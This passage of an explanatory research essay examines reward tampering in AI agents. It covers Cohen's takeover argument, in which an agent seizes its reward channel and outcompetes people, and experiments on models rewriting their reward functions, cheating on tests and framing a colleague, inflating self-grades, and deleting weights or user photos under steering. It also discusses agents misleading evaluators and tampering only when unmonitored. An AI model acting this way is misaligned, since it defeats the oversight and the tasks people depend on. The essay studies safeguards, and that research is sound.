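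Sharing a sensor between the agent and the reward function also gives some protection against tampering. An agent that fakes the picture on its only camera can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's picture and still see, so a separate camera may make tampering more attractive. Brains face a similar trade-off when they suppress pain in the spinal cord.

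Everitt and colleagues accept that developers could also isolate or encrypt the reward process, but don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable. Their designs are instead meant to remove the agent's motive to tamper with its reward. Developers can combine these designs, for example by basing reward on the agent's beliefs and also having the agent ignore future changes to its reward function. None of the designs specifies what the agent should be rewarded for.

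### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would probably take control of how the reward reaches it, with catastrophic results. Cohen restated the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They are easier to follow with an example, such as a cleaning robot whose owner rewards it by pressing a button when the floor is clean.

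The argument assumes that an advanced agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can. The robot will therefore consider both that reward comes from clean floors and that it comes from the button. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, because the owner has pressed the button only when the floor was clean.

The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the button explanation. This assumption seems least likely to hold for narrow agents. Cohen accepts that an agent which has only seen chessboards might well settle on "reward comes from winning", which is much simpler than a theory about a memory cell in a computer somewhere on Earth. But an agent that does useful work in the real world already has to model computers, offices and people, so a theory about a button adds little complexity.

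Next, the agent must understand what it could gain by learning which explanation is right, and the test must risk little reward. The robot can test the two explanations by pressing the button itself while the floor is dirty. Suppose it normally earns 0.6 a step, would earn 1 a step if it controlled the button, and gives the button explanation only a 1% chance of being right. Over 1,000 steps, the test has a 1% chance of gaining 400 and a 99% chance of losing 0.6, so it gains about 3.4 on average. Over ten steps, the possible gain is only 4, so the test loses about 0.55 on average. A curious agent with a long future therefore runs the test and finds that the button works.

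The last two assumptions take the agent from pressing a button to taking over. One is that an agent with enough kinds of action available probably has some way to secure lasting control of its reward, unless someone can give a theoretical reason why it doesn't. The other is that an advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, such as its owner, in a winnable contest. The agent might keep competing even after it controls the button, because more energy and better defences could always make losing it slightly less likely. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as an agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving none for growing food.

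Designers can try to make each assumption false, and Cohen discusses several ways. An agent that plans only a short way ahead won't find the test worth running. An agent that stops learning after training can't learn from the result. An agent that stays close to imitating people may not pursue such tests at all, and one sealed in a room with its operator may have no way to reach the outside world. Cohen worries that developers will give up these protections because agents that plan far ahead and keep learning are more useful. Cohen adds up generous estimates for every way of avoiding disaster and still gets at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. That figure combines personal judgements, many of them about politics, so it adds little to the argument.

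Cohen also thinks that judging by the present reward function misses the main danger. If the agent already knows its reward function, Cohen sees no reason for it to model the function as something it could change, so function tampering hardly arises. Input tampering remains, and Cohen thinks the proposed solution works only if designers can give the agent a complete model of the world. Everitt and colleagues require only that the reward function can read the agent's learned beliefs. That requirement is weaker in theory, but it may be almost as hard to meet for an agent that models the world better than its designers do.

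### Whether training by reward produces an agent that seeks reward

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner challenged that assumption in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training by reward need not produce what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Given the choice between eating a pizza for no reward and getting the reward without the pizza, a reward optimizer takes the reward.

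In the common training methods that Turner discusses, the agent tries an action, and the training procedure then adjusts the agent's internal connections to make actions that earned more reward than usual more likely. Reward changes the agent, but the agent doesn't have to represent reward or care about it. If reward always followed collecting diamonds, training may produce an agent that seeks diamonds. That agent would judge a chance to tamper with its reward by what it cares about now. In the ten-step example, it would compare 0 with 6, as the realistic agent does, though nobody designed it to.

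Training also can't directly strengthen an action that never happens. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering on each of 10,000 training runs, it has about a 1% chance of tampering at least once.

Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what raises the score in each game and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent with this skill would consider using it elsewhere and find that it works.

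The example shows that a capable agent must be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that reward is what the agent ultimately cares about. A monk may understand that a drug would feel better than meditation and refuse it because taking it would change what he wants. But a trained agent might not have the monk's settled values. If high scores were the only thing its many training tasks had in common, it would be fairly natural for the agent to learn to seek them.

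Turner and Cohen also disagree about what follows from the fact that most people don't try to maximise the dopamine in their brains. Turner thinks it suggests that a creature can learn from reward without making reward its goal. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because many of their goals are innate. For example, they feel attracted to others before they have any romantic experience. Cohen therefore considers people's lack of interest in dopamine little evidence about a machine that gets all its goals from reward. This weakens the human comparison but doesn't establish Cohen's own view, since training a machine with reward could still give it goals other than reward.

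In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest is designed to optimize reward, so Cohen's argument applies to it much more directly. Theory alone can't settle what agents trained in the way Turner describes end up pursuing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) is one of the studies that have since tested trained models.

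Olds's rats fit Turner's account in one respect, because they worked for the current only after they had received some. Turner's argument is therefore most reassuring about agents that have never tampered successfully. If an agent happened to tamper during training, it would receive a reward of 9 instead of 6 for that run, and the training procedure would make it more likely to tamper again.

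## Experiments on AI agents with access to their reward, evaluator or memory, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to tamper with their reward. They trained models on a series of tasks designed to encourage cheating, each easier to cheat at than the last, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which the training had not included. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models rewrote it, in less than 1% of trials. Training them not to cheat, or to be harmless, did not eliminate the tampering. So training that encourages cheating can occasionally lead to reward tampering.

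MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that learning to exploit rewards can change a model's behaviour in other situations. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized open model. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Its behaviour did not get worse in runs where it never learned to cheat.

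Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider change, although the model still cheated. Training it beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents with the same message made its behaviour worse. The model described cheating favourably, but after learning to cheat it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model can therefore learn different things from the same reward for the same cheating, which supports Turner's view that reward doesn't determine what an agent ends up pursuing. But Jose and Stastny note that another group found no benefit from calling cheating acceptable, so this approach may not work on every model.

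Frontier models, the most capable ones available, can exploit a reward without any such training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of simple grid worlds in which frontier models earned a high visible reward while failing a hidden safety goal. Reinforcement learning did not correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

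### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting studied a more direct form of access, in which a model's own grade is its reward. They first proved that an ideal agent would inflate the grade. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let each step's reward count γ times as much as the one before. Assume that tampering is always possible and always pays 1, while honest work pays at most r, which is less than 1. Then:

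value of tampering at every step = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

value of working once, then doing the best thing ≤ r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r. If r is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, tampering throughout is worth 10 and working for one step first is worth at most 9.6. This result, the dominance lemma, holds however heavily the agent discounts future reward, because tampering gives the higher reward immediately. But the proof would no longer apply if tampering sometimes failed or became unavailable.

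Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, an outside grade determined the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

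When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the grade came from outside. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to solve a task and to inflate its grades.

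When the self-grade no longer counted, inflation on summaries fell to about 0.55, and it was near zero or negative on the other tasks. The remaining 0.55 may partly reflect Africa and Ting's use of ROUGE to measure accuracy. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Comparing the two conditions is more informative than either figure alone, because the model received the same self-grading instructions in both.

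Training reinforces any high grade that the model happens to give itself, so the result can occur even if the model doesn't want reward. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly. A model that understood its situation might also inflate a grade that didn't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers released it.

### Confidence and majority votes as rewards

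Developers often lack correct answers to train on, so some reward a model for being confident or for giving the answer it gives most often. This is a less obvious kind of self-grading. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does. If the model gives its most common answer with probability p, an update can raise that probability at most to:

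new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The value of k is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move. If k is 2, an answer the model gives 40% of the time could rise to 57%, 73% and 84% over three updates. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is correct, so training strengthens the model's first preference even if it is wrong.

He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on a large set of maths problems. At first, majority-vote training worked at least as well as training with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported the same early success, after which training made the models' answers more consistent at the expense of correctness.

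Rewarding models for confidence failed in other ways. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Ten parts with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while two give 0.81, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average uncertainty made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

A reward for accurate prediction can have a similar effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that when language-model agents were trained with a standard method and kept receiving a reward for predicting their next observation, all eleven runs collapsed. In a simulated household, the agents' predictions became almost perfect while their success at the tasks fell to almost nothing. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent also made its observations trivial to predict, but it needed a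 delusion box to do so.

Self-generated rewards can still help when a model's first preferences are mostly right. He and colleagues trained Qwen on 25 problems one at a time, which changed whether its answer was correct on only three. In six further runs, each on a problem where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Small, specialised sets of problems also avoided the collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines, as a possible explanation, whether errors across a batch of problems have something in common, since errors that don't could largely cancel out.

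*Co-rewarding* (2025) reduced collapse by taking the reward from a different view of the data and separating it from the model currently in training. He and colleagues had more lasting success with tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding it. A program that runs the model's code, for example, applies the same test however confident the model becomes. Their evidence for this is preliminary, and the experiments on collapse mostly used one tiny model. They found that the timing of the collapse depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy at the start, so a better-calibrated frontier model might take longer to collapse.

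### Agents that can reset their own needs

Homeostatic reward, which an agent receives for reducing a need, has a limited total. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit makes it safe to let an agent tamper with the reward. In a small grid world, an agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal quickly earned a reward of nearly 1. The agent also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly.

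Metoyer defined the total need, D, as the sum of the three squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward at each step was the fall in D. Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ, where t = T

Everything between the first and last terms cancels. Since D can't be negative, the agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise this limit. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, D₁ is subtracted in full but only 99% of it is added back.

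Some agents also had a free action that set all their needs to zero, a form of input tampering. A reset only changes the value of D, so an agent that never reached the goal could still earn at most 0.75. An agent that reset on the first step would collect the full 0.75 and could then earn more only by reaching the goal. In the 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the best routes used the reset once or twice, reached the goal and earned at least 1.46 after discounting, so abandoning the task was never the best policy.

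Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Agents that could reset their need signal solved the first task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents that could not. In a second task, the counts were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The need signal itself was useful. In one setting of the first task, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with only the reward for reaching the goal, 20 of 20 when they also had the need signal, and 1 of 20 when they could reset it.

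The agents' choices stayed close to random, which doesn't support the conclusion that they preferred the reset to the task. When needs grew slowly, they pressed reset on about 6% or 10% of steps, depending on a training setting, less than the 14% expected from choosing at random among seven actions. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once during training, typically quite early, but most never learned to do so reliably, rather than learning the task and then giving it up for the reset.

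Metoyer suggested a reason but did not test it. An agent acting at random would press reset about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it learned anything. The frequent small rewards might then keep it from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The trained agents did collect 93% to 96% of the maximum need reward.

### Putting a price on the reset

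Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset in the first task.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on reset | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 steps |

With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, agents pressed reset about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, which still left a net gain from a need reward of up to 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, 27 presses would have lost them 2.7. Seven of the 20 agents still used the reset at least once per episode at that penalty, but all 20 solved the task. It was therefore enough for the penalty to make constant tampering a net loss, even though some tampering continued. Agents learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than with a penalty of 1 or no reset.

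Metoyer had not expected a tampering penalty of 0.1 to work, and predicted before the experiment that 17 of 20 agents would still tamper and only 3 would solve the task. The results failed to support 9 of 23 hypotheses. Several of these concerned "farming", in which an agent repeatedly relieves the same need, for instance by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer expected farming in the second task too, in 12 of 20 runs when needs grew fastest, but it didn't persist in any. A formula for how tempting farming should be also failed to predict how many agents did it. The prediction that needs which keep growing would speed up learning failed as well.

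Metoyer reported the failed predictions along with the successful ones, which makes the main result more credible. But the result comes from one learning method in two simple worlds, and Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages random behaviour. That setting could matter a lot, because the agents that failed were nearly random. Still, the result reveals a gap in the earlier theory, which is about whether an agent would gain by tampering. These agents abandoned the task even though they gained nothing by doing so.

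### Agents that read their own internal states

Access to an internal signal might also help an agent. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave simple learning agents an estimate of their own "pain", here only a number between 0 and 1. Each agent inferred this number from whether its recent results had been good or bad, and the number lowered its reward. The agents looked for food that moved every 1,250 steps. In one comparison, where the rest of the reward came only from reaching the food, the best agent without the signal spent an average of about 1,587 of 5,000 steps at the food, compared with 3,102 for the best with a "normal pain" model and 4,143 for the best with a "chronic pain" model.

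The chronic agents' success probably had little to do with reading an internal state. In their model, bad results were equally likely whether or not the agent was in pain, so results carried no information about pain and the estimate stayed at about 0.78. With the settings of the best agent in this comparison, the reward was about −0.7 on an ordinary step and about 0 at the food. A constant penalty probably helps because it makes the actions an agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so the agent explores more. The normal model did respond to results, and its agents also did much better than those without the signal, but some of their advantage may have the same cause.

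Language models can sometimes detect changes to their internal activity. Experimenters test this by steering a model, which means adding an activity pattern associated with a concept, and asking whether it notices anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, frontier models of 2025, detected the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a smaller model, Qwen-32B, from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model may have information about its own state that it doesn't report when simply asked.

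A model that can detect such a state might also act to change it. In an experiment described in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B seemed to act more to escape a bad state than to seek a good one. When it had a tool to remove steering, it used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in a random direction. It sometimes used the tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. When it could give itself positive steering, it did so in at most 13.5% of conversations, not clearly more than the 10% without any steering.

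Another experiment gives a reason not to assume that a model in such a state wants relief. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in 25 open models a pattern associated with descriptions of pain. They then steered three Qwen models towards it and offered them buttons, as researchers offer painkillers to injured animals. The steered models chose buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered no relief. When one model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time.

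Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. Before steering them, they trained the models to stop denying that they feel pain, so the original models might behave differently. None of these steering experiments used the state as a training reward or showed that a model feels anything.

### Agents that write their own memories

Many AI agents now keep notes on earlier tasks and consult them later, which lets them improve without further training. If an agent also decides which notes to trust, it controls a kind of reward. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4, a frontier model from earlier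 in 2026, marked 41%.

These mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an agent with a clean memory gets 40% of tasks wrong, and approves half of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. Wrong answers then make up 27% of its approved notes. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated from a database task that each extra 10 percentage points of wrong notes adds about 3.8 percentage points to the error rate. In their model, the share of wrong notes in this example would rise to about 41% and then level off.

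A stronger grader did not help much. In Haiku's memory, the correlation between a note's grade and its correctness was 0.22. Regrading the notes with GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, because GPT-5.4 tended to make the same mistakes. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. The most important factor was that the checker's errors differed from the agent's, which using a more capable model doesn't guarantee.

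Flawed notes can still be better than none. On the database task, agents got 52.4% right without a memory and 54.0% with a memory they graded themselves. Lowering the grades of suspicious notes raised the score to 56.9%. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports greater damage in a driving agent, where errors planted in its memory made performance drop quickly within 500 runs.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 models, most of them recent and several from frontier developers, in 256 invented situations. Each situation included two tools and a log of hundreds of runs that clearly showed which tool was more reliable. A model read about a run in which the more reliable tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model read the log, the failure and the lesson, then chose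 a tool.

With that lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. The failure therefore did little harm until a model turned it into advice. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, there was reason to suspect a continuing fault, so not every choice of the worse tool was a clear mistake.

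Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models were clearly misled, while the effect was small or absent in three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, and two GPT-6 models. Because each model read only its own lessons, the experiment doesn't show whether the less affected models wrote better lessons or were more sceptical of bad ones. It also tested only one choice after one note, and doesn't show how often models are misled in real work.

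Better instructions helped the models Nakayashiki tested avoid the worse tool. They chose it 7.5% of the time when told to judge a decision by what was known beforehand, and 3.1% of the time when given one neutral instruction for both successes and failures that also let them say nothing needed to change. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad lessons often helped with similar tasks but harmed performance on others, and that limiting where a lesson applied could keep much of the benefit. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could choose how to manage their memory mostly kept past episodes unchanged, and did better than agents that had to keep condensing them into general lessons.

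## Which biological restrictions carry over to AI agents

An AI agent that grades its own work or edits its own notes faces fewer limits on altering its feedback than a frightened rat faces on suppressing its pain. Copying the rat's limits might help, but only if they would protect an agent for the same reasons they protect the rat. Africa and Ting's theory offers a way to check this. In the theory, an agent gains from wireheading when it can affect the channel that measures its reward, it can keep doing so round after round, and the false reward stays higher than the reward it would get without tampering. A restriction that breaks any of these conditions should at least weaken the agent's motive to tamper.

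### Triggers the agent does not control

Animals mostly get pain relief because of a competing need, such as escape or food, not because they want relief. Songbirds' learning signals are restricted in a similar way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how a young bird practises a song it has heard from an older one, while dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stops changing. The correction switches off only when there is a mate to sing to, so the bird can't escape it just by singing badly.

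In an AI agent, the counterpart would be a separate program that weakens a penalty in response to inputs the agent can't write. For example, a delivery robot might stop losing points for wearing out its battery while a fire alarm is ringing. Balduzzi's simulated body comes closest to testing this. Its hunger weakened its injury signal, which helped it survive when food was scarce. But that body couldn't fake hunger, whereas a robot might well be able to set off an alarm.

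*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, quotes an argument that an agent rewarded for repairing its injuries would injure itself to have more to repair, and that one rewarded for returning to safety would go looking for danger. A robot that benefits from fire alarms has the same kind of motive to set them off. But suppose it loses 5 points an hour to battery wear, and an alarm stops both the wear and deliveries worth 8 points an hour. A false alarm then leaves it 3 points an hour worse off, so it has no reason to set one off. Similarly, hunger and fear relieve pain in animals but are usually worse than the pain, so animals have little reason to seek them out for relief.

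### Relief that is short, partial or local

Natural pain relief usually ends within minutes, which suggests putting a time limit on an agent's relief. Metoyer's experiment indicates that a time limit alone may not be enough. Relief wore off as the agents' needs grew back after each reset, but the agents still failed to learn the task. When needs grew four times as fast, agents with the reset solved the task in only 1 of 40 runs. They pressed reset on 27% or 19% of steps, depending on a training setting, compared with 6% or 10% when needs grew slowly.

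Making relief temporary offers little protection if the agent can renew it immediately. A waiting period would copy the biological limit better, because it breaks Africa and Ting's second condition. An agent that pressed reset on 27% of steps would press it about 170 times in a full episode of 640 steps. If it had to wait 100 steps between presses, it could press at most seven times. Metoyer didn't test this, so the waiting period is still an analogy.

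Brains also usually weaken a signal without removing it. Designers could similarly cap how much an agent can reduce a penalty. Suppose an unsafe shortcut gains an agent 6 points and carries a penalty of 10. If the agent can remove 30% of the penalty, it still loses 1 point overall by taking the shortcut, but if it can remove half, it gains 1 point. A cap therefore works only if designers know roughly how much an agent could gain from a shortcut.

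Some relief is also local, as when a placebo cream works only on the patch of skin where people expect it to. A coding agent could similarly be allowed to ignore one test known to be broken, while every other test still counts. *When Should Agents Remember?* provides some indirect support for this, as it found that limiting where a remembered lesson applied could keep much of its benefit.

### Keeping the original signal

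A fleeing animal probably loses some information about its wound, because its brain has to weaken the pain signal close to where it enters the spinal cord. Software doesn't have this problem, since copying a number takes almost no computation. A program could send a weakened penalty to the part of the agent that is acting and save the original for training in a log that the agent can't change. The agent would get through the emergency and still learn from the full penalty.

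In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) tested whether a record of past pain is useful. In the main simulation, the workers are floor layers whose knees wear out at different rates. A worker can't learn its own rate without damaging its knees. Each year, it chooses the best-paid mix of jobs whose expected pain stays below a limit. It feels the pain of a job only while doing that job, so a worker that forgets the pain will treat the job as harmless and go back to it.

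| What the simulated worker does | Average age when the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |

Workers with the short memory returned to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while those with the full memory never did. Across 2,000 simulated knees, feeling and remembering pain never shortened a working life, though it lowered output in 23% of cases.

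Remembering past pain did not always help. A simulated care robot lasted 52 months without a pain signal, 323 months with one, and only 289 months when it also remembered past pain. The robot could already work out the strain of every activity from its motors, so old readings added nothing useful. A simulated rover gained 196 months from sensing its wear and hardly any more from remembering it. Being cautious from the start gained it 181 months. Maass argues that a pain signal is useful only where a danger is hard for the individual to predict, easy to avoid and very harmful to ignore. The rover's wear followed predictably from its load, so it did not meet the first condition.

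The results are good evidence that a record can be worth keeping. But none of these agents could alter its pain signal or its record, so the results don't show that locking the record prevents tampering.

### Prices and two-way gates

The brain's pain pathway can increase pain as well as relieve it. An AI agent's counterpart might be a reviewer who can raise a penalty as well as cancel it. Suppose an agent has lost 4 points and asks for them back. The reviewer cancels the penalty if the request is justified and doubles it to 8 if it isn't. On average, the agent gains from asking only if its chance of success is above 50%. No experiment supports this analogy, and it depends on a reviewer who can recognise a justified request.

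The evidence for penalizing misuse is better, since a penalty of 0.1 for each reset returned Metoyer's agents to the task. Metoyer also calculated the penalty at which an ideal agent in a simplified version of the grid would stop using the reset. It was about 0.011 when needs grew slowly and 0.035 when they grew four times as fast. Relief that wears off sooner therefore seems to need a higher penalty, because the agent has more reason to renew it.

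The penalty also has to arrive in time to affect the choice. Gwern recounts years of failed attempts to build pain prosthetics, gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and gave warnings, for people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient now and the injury would come later. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

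These patients had almost unrestricted access to an artificial pain signal and misused it even though they understood its purpose. They could flip a switch to avoid the immediate pain of the shocks, while the harm from their wounds was real but delayed. An AI agent that can edit the record of what it owes is in the same position.

### Access to reward, evaluator and memory

The right restriction depends on what an agent can reach and what it can do there.

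| Access | Legitimate use | Main danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the reward | Learn which attempts went wrong | Find ways to score without doing the task | Keep some checks hidden |
| Influence the reward | Earn it by doing the task | Create false emergencies that reduce penalties | Use triggers the agent can't produce |
| Modify the reward | Try rewards that speed up learning | Set the reward to its maximum | Judge each change by a separate outcome |
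| Read the evaluator | Learn what the designers want | Aim at the evaluator's blind spots | Add an evaluator that makes different mistakes |
| Influence the evaluator | Explain the work or appeal a wrong grade | Flatter or mislead the evaluator | Settle appeals with outside evidence |
| Modify the evaluator | Repair a broken test | Delete the tests it fails | Have someone else approve the repair |
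| Read the memory | Reuse what worked | Repeat an old mistake as fact | Store the evidence with each note |
| Influence the memory | Choose which tasks to practise | Practise only what it already does well | Set some tasks from outside |
| Modify the memory | Correct a wrong note | Erase a failure | Keep an original the agent can't change |

Experiments support only a few of these safeguards. Africa and Ting found that reward stayed correlated with accuracy when a model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, which supports separating the evaluator from the agent. Asadolahi and colleagues found that a checker with outside evidence judged an agent's notes much better than a stronger model without that evidence. Most of the other safeguards are ordinary precautions or analogies, and they may fail against an agent that is trying to get around them.

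### Slow selection as a backstop

Evolution selects brains for survival and reproduction, not for feeling good. The closest counterpart in AI is a final evaluator that ignores the agent's own reward. Gwern argues that in many successful systems, a slow outer test measures what matters, while a fast inner process learns from signals that only approximate it.

A business owner who learned only whether the business went bankrupt would learn far too slowly, because that one fact would be the only feedback on millions of decisions. The owner could learn much faster from daily sales figures, but a manager can chase sales while the business loses money. Businesses that do this eventually go bankrupt, however good their internal figures look.

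Gwern's main AI example is a 2018 experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each game, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Between games, an outer process replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and the alterations included changes to their internal rewards. This process counted only wins and losses, so an agent that earned many points while its team lost would eventually be replaced. The experiment shows that a separate final test can shape useful inner rewards, but not that such a test can control an agent able to alter the result of the match.

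Gwern thinks pain does a similar job within one lifetime by forcing the state of the body into a person's plans. Without pain, a mind could feel good whenever it followed its plan, even while running across burning sand to reach water, and nothing would make it stop if the water wasn't there. Gwern goes too far in concluding that people cannot override pain, since brains turn it down during escape and while eating. But the argument still works if something other than the plan being checked turns the pain down.

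Selection works as a backstop only when designs copy themselves accurately, differ from one another, and succeed or fail because of those differences. Gwern points out that companies rarely copy themselves accurately, which may be why bankruptcy improves them so little. AI developers can copy software perfectly, which gives them an advantage here.

Tests of AI agents also have a problem that evolution didn't have. An animal can't persuade a predator that it has already escaped, but an agent may be able to persuade a human or model evaluator that it has done work it hasn't done. If misleading the evaluator raises an agent's score, selection will favour agents that do so. Even a test that agents can't mislead can remove only the faults that appear during the test. If 5 agents in 100 tamper only when nobody is checking, all 100 will pass a test that monitors them throughout.

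### Do older circuits keep the cortex in line?

A related argument is that the brain may contain its own backstop. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and builds plans from experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes fix most of its rules, and it sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning part.

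The steering part has to reward thoughts it can't interpret. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The brainstem has no concept of a colleague, and genes can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent one. Byrnes proposes that certain circuits learn to predict what the steering part is about to do, such as make the person flinch or cry. These predictions translate a complicated thought into terms the steering part can use.

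Some indirect evidence supports the division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which makes sense if evolution put many specific instructions there. The brainstem pathway for pain relief also fits, since it can work without the forebrain. But the circuits thought to translate thoughts are still hypothetical.

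In online discussion of the model, a critic objected that it might work only while the cortex and the steering part are fairly evenly matched. A much stronger cortex could trick the steering part into giving it more reward, or block further corrections. Byrnes agreed, and expected that by default a sufficiently clever learner would end up locking in whatever values it had at the time. Designers might avoid this by using several AI systems, with tools for inspecting the learner, as the steering part. They might also train the learner not to want to undermine the steering part. Byrnes wasn't confident that either approach would work.

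People are weak evidence both that older brain circuits can steer a learner very reliably and that the learner can resist. Almost every child learns to speak, which probably depends on older circuits marking speech as important. But people also go on hunger strike, and the patients with pain prosthetics defeated a signal meant to protect them. A person who resists an old craving usually counts that as a success, but AI designers are in the position of the older circuits, and a learner that resists their steering may be a disaster for them.

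Byrnes's *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* still treats how to use a brain-like learning algorithm safely as an unsolved technical problem. The argument also matters less for AI that isn't built like a brain, and today's leading language models learn quite differently from brains.

### Where the comparison breaks down

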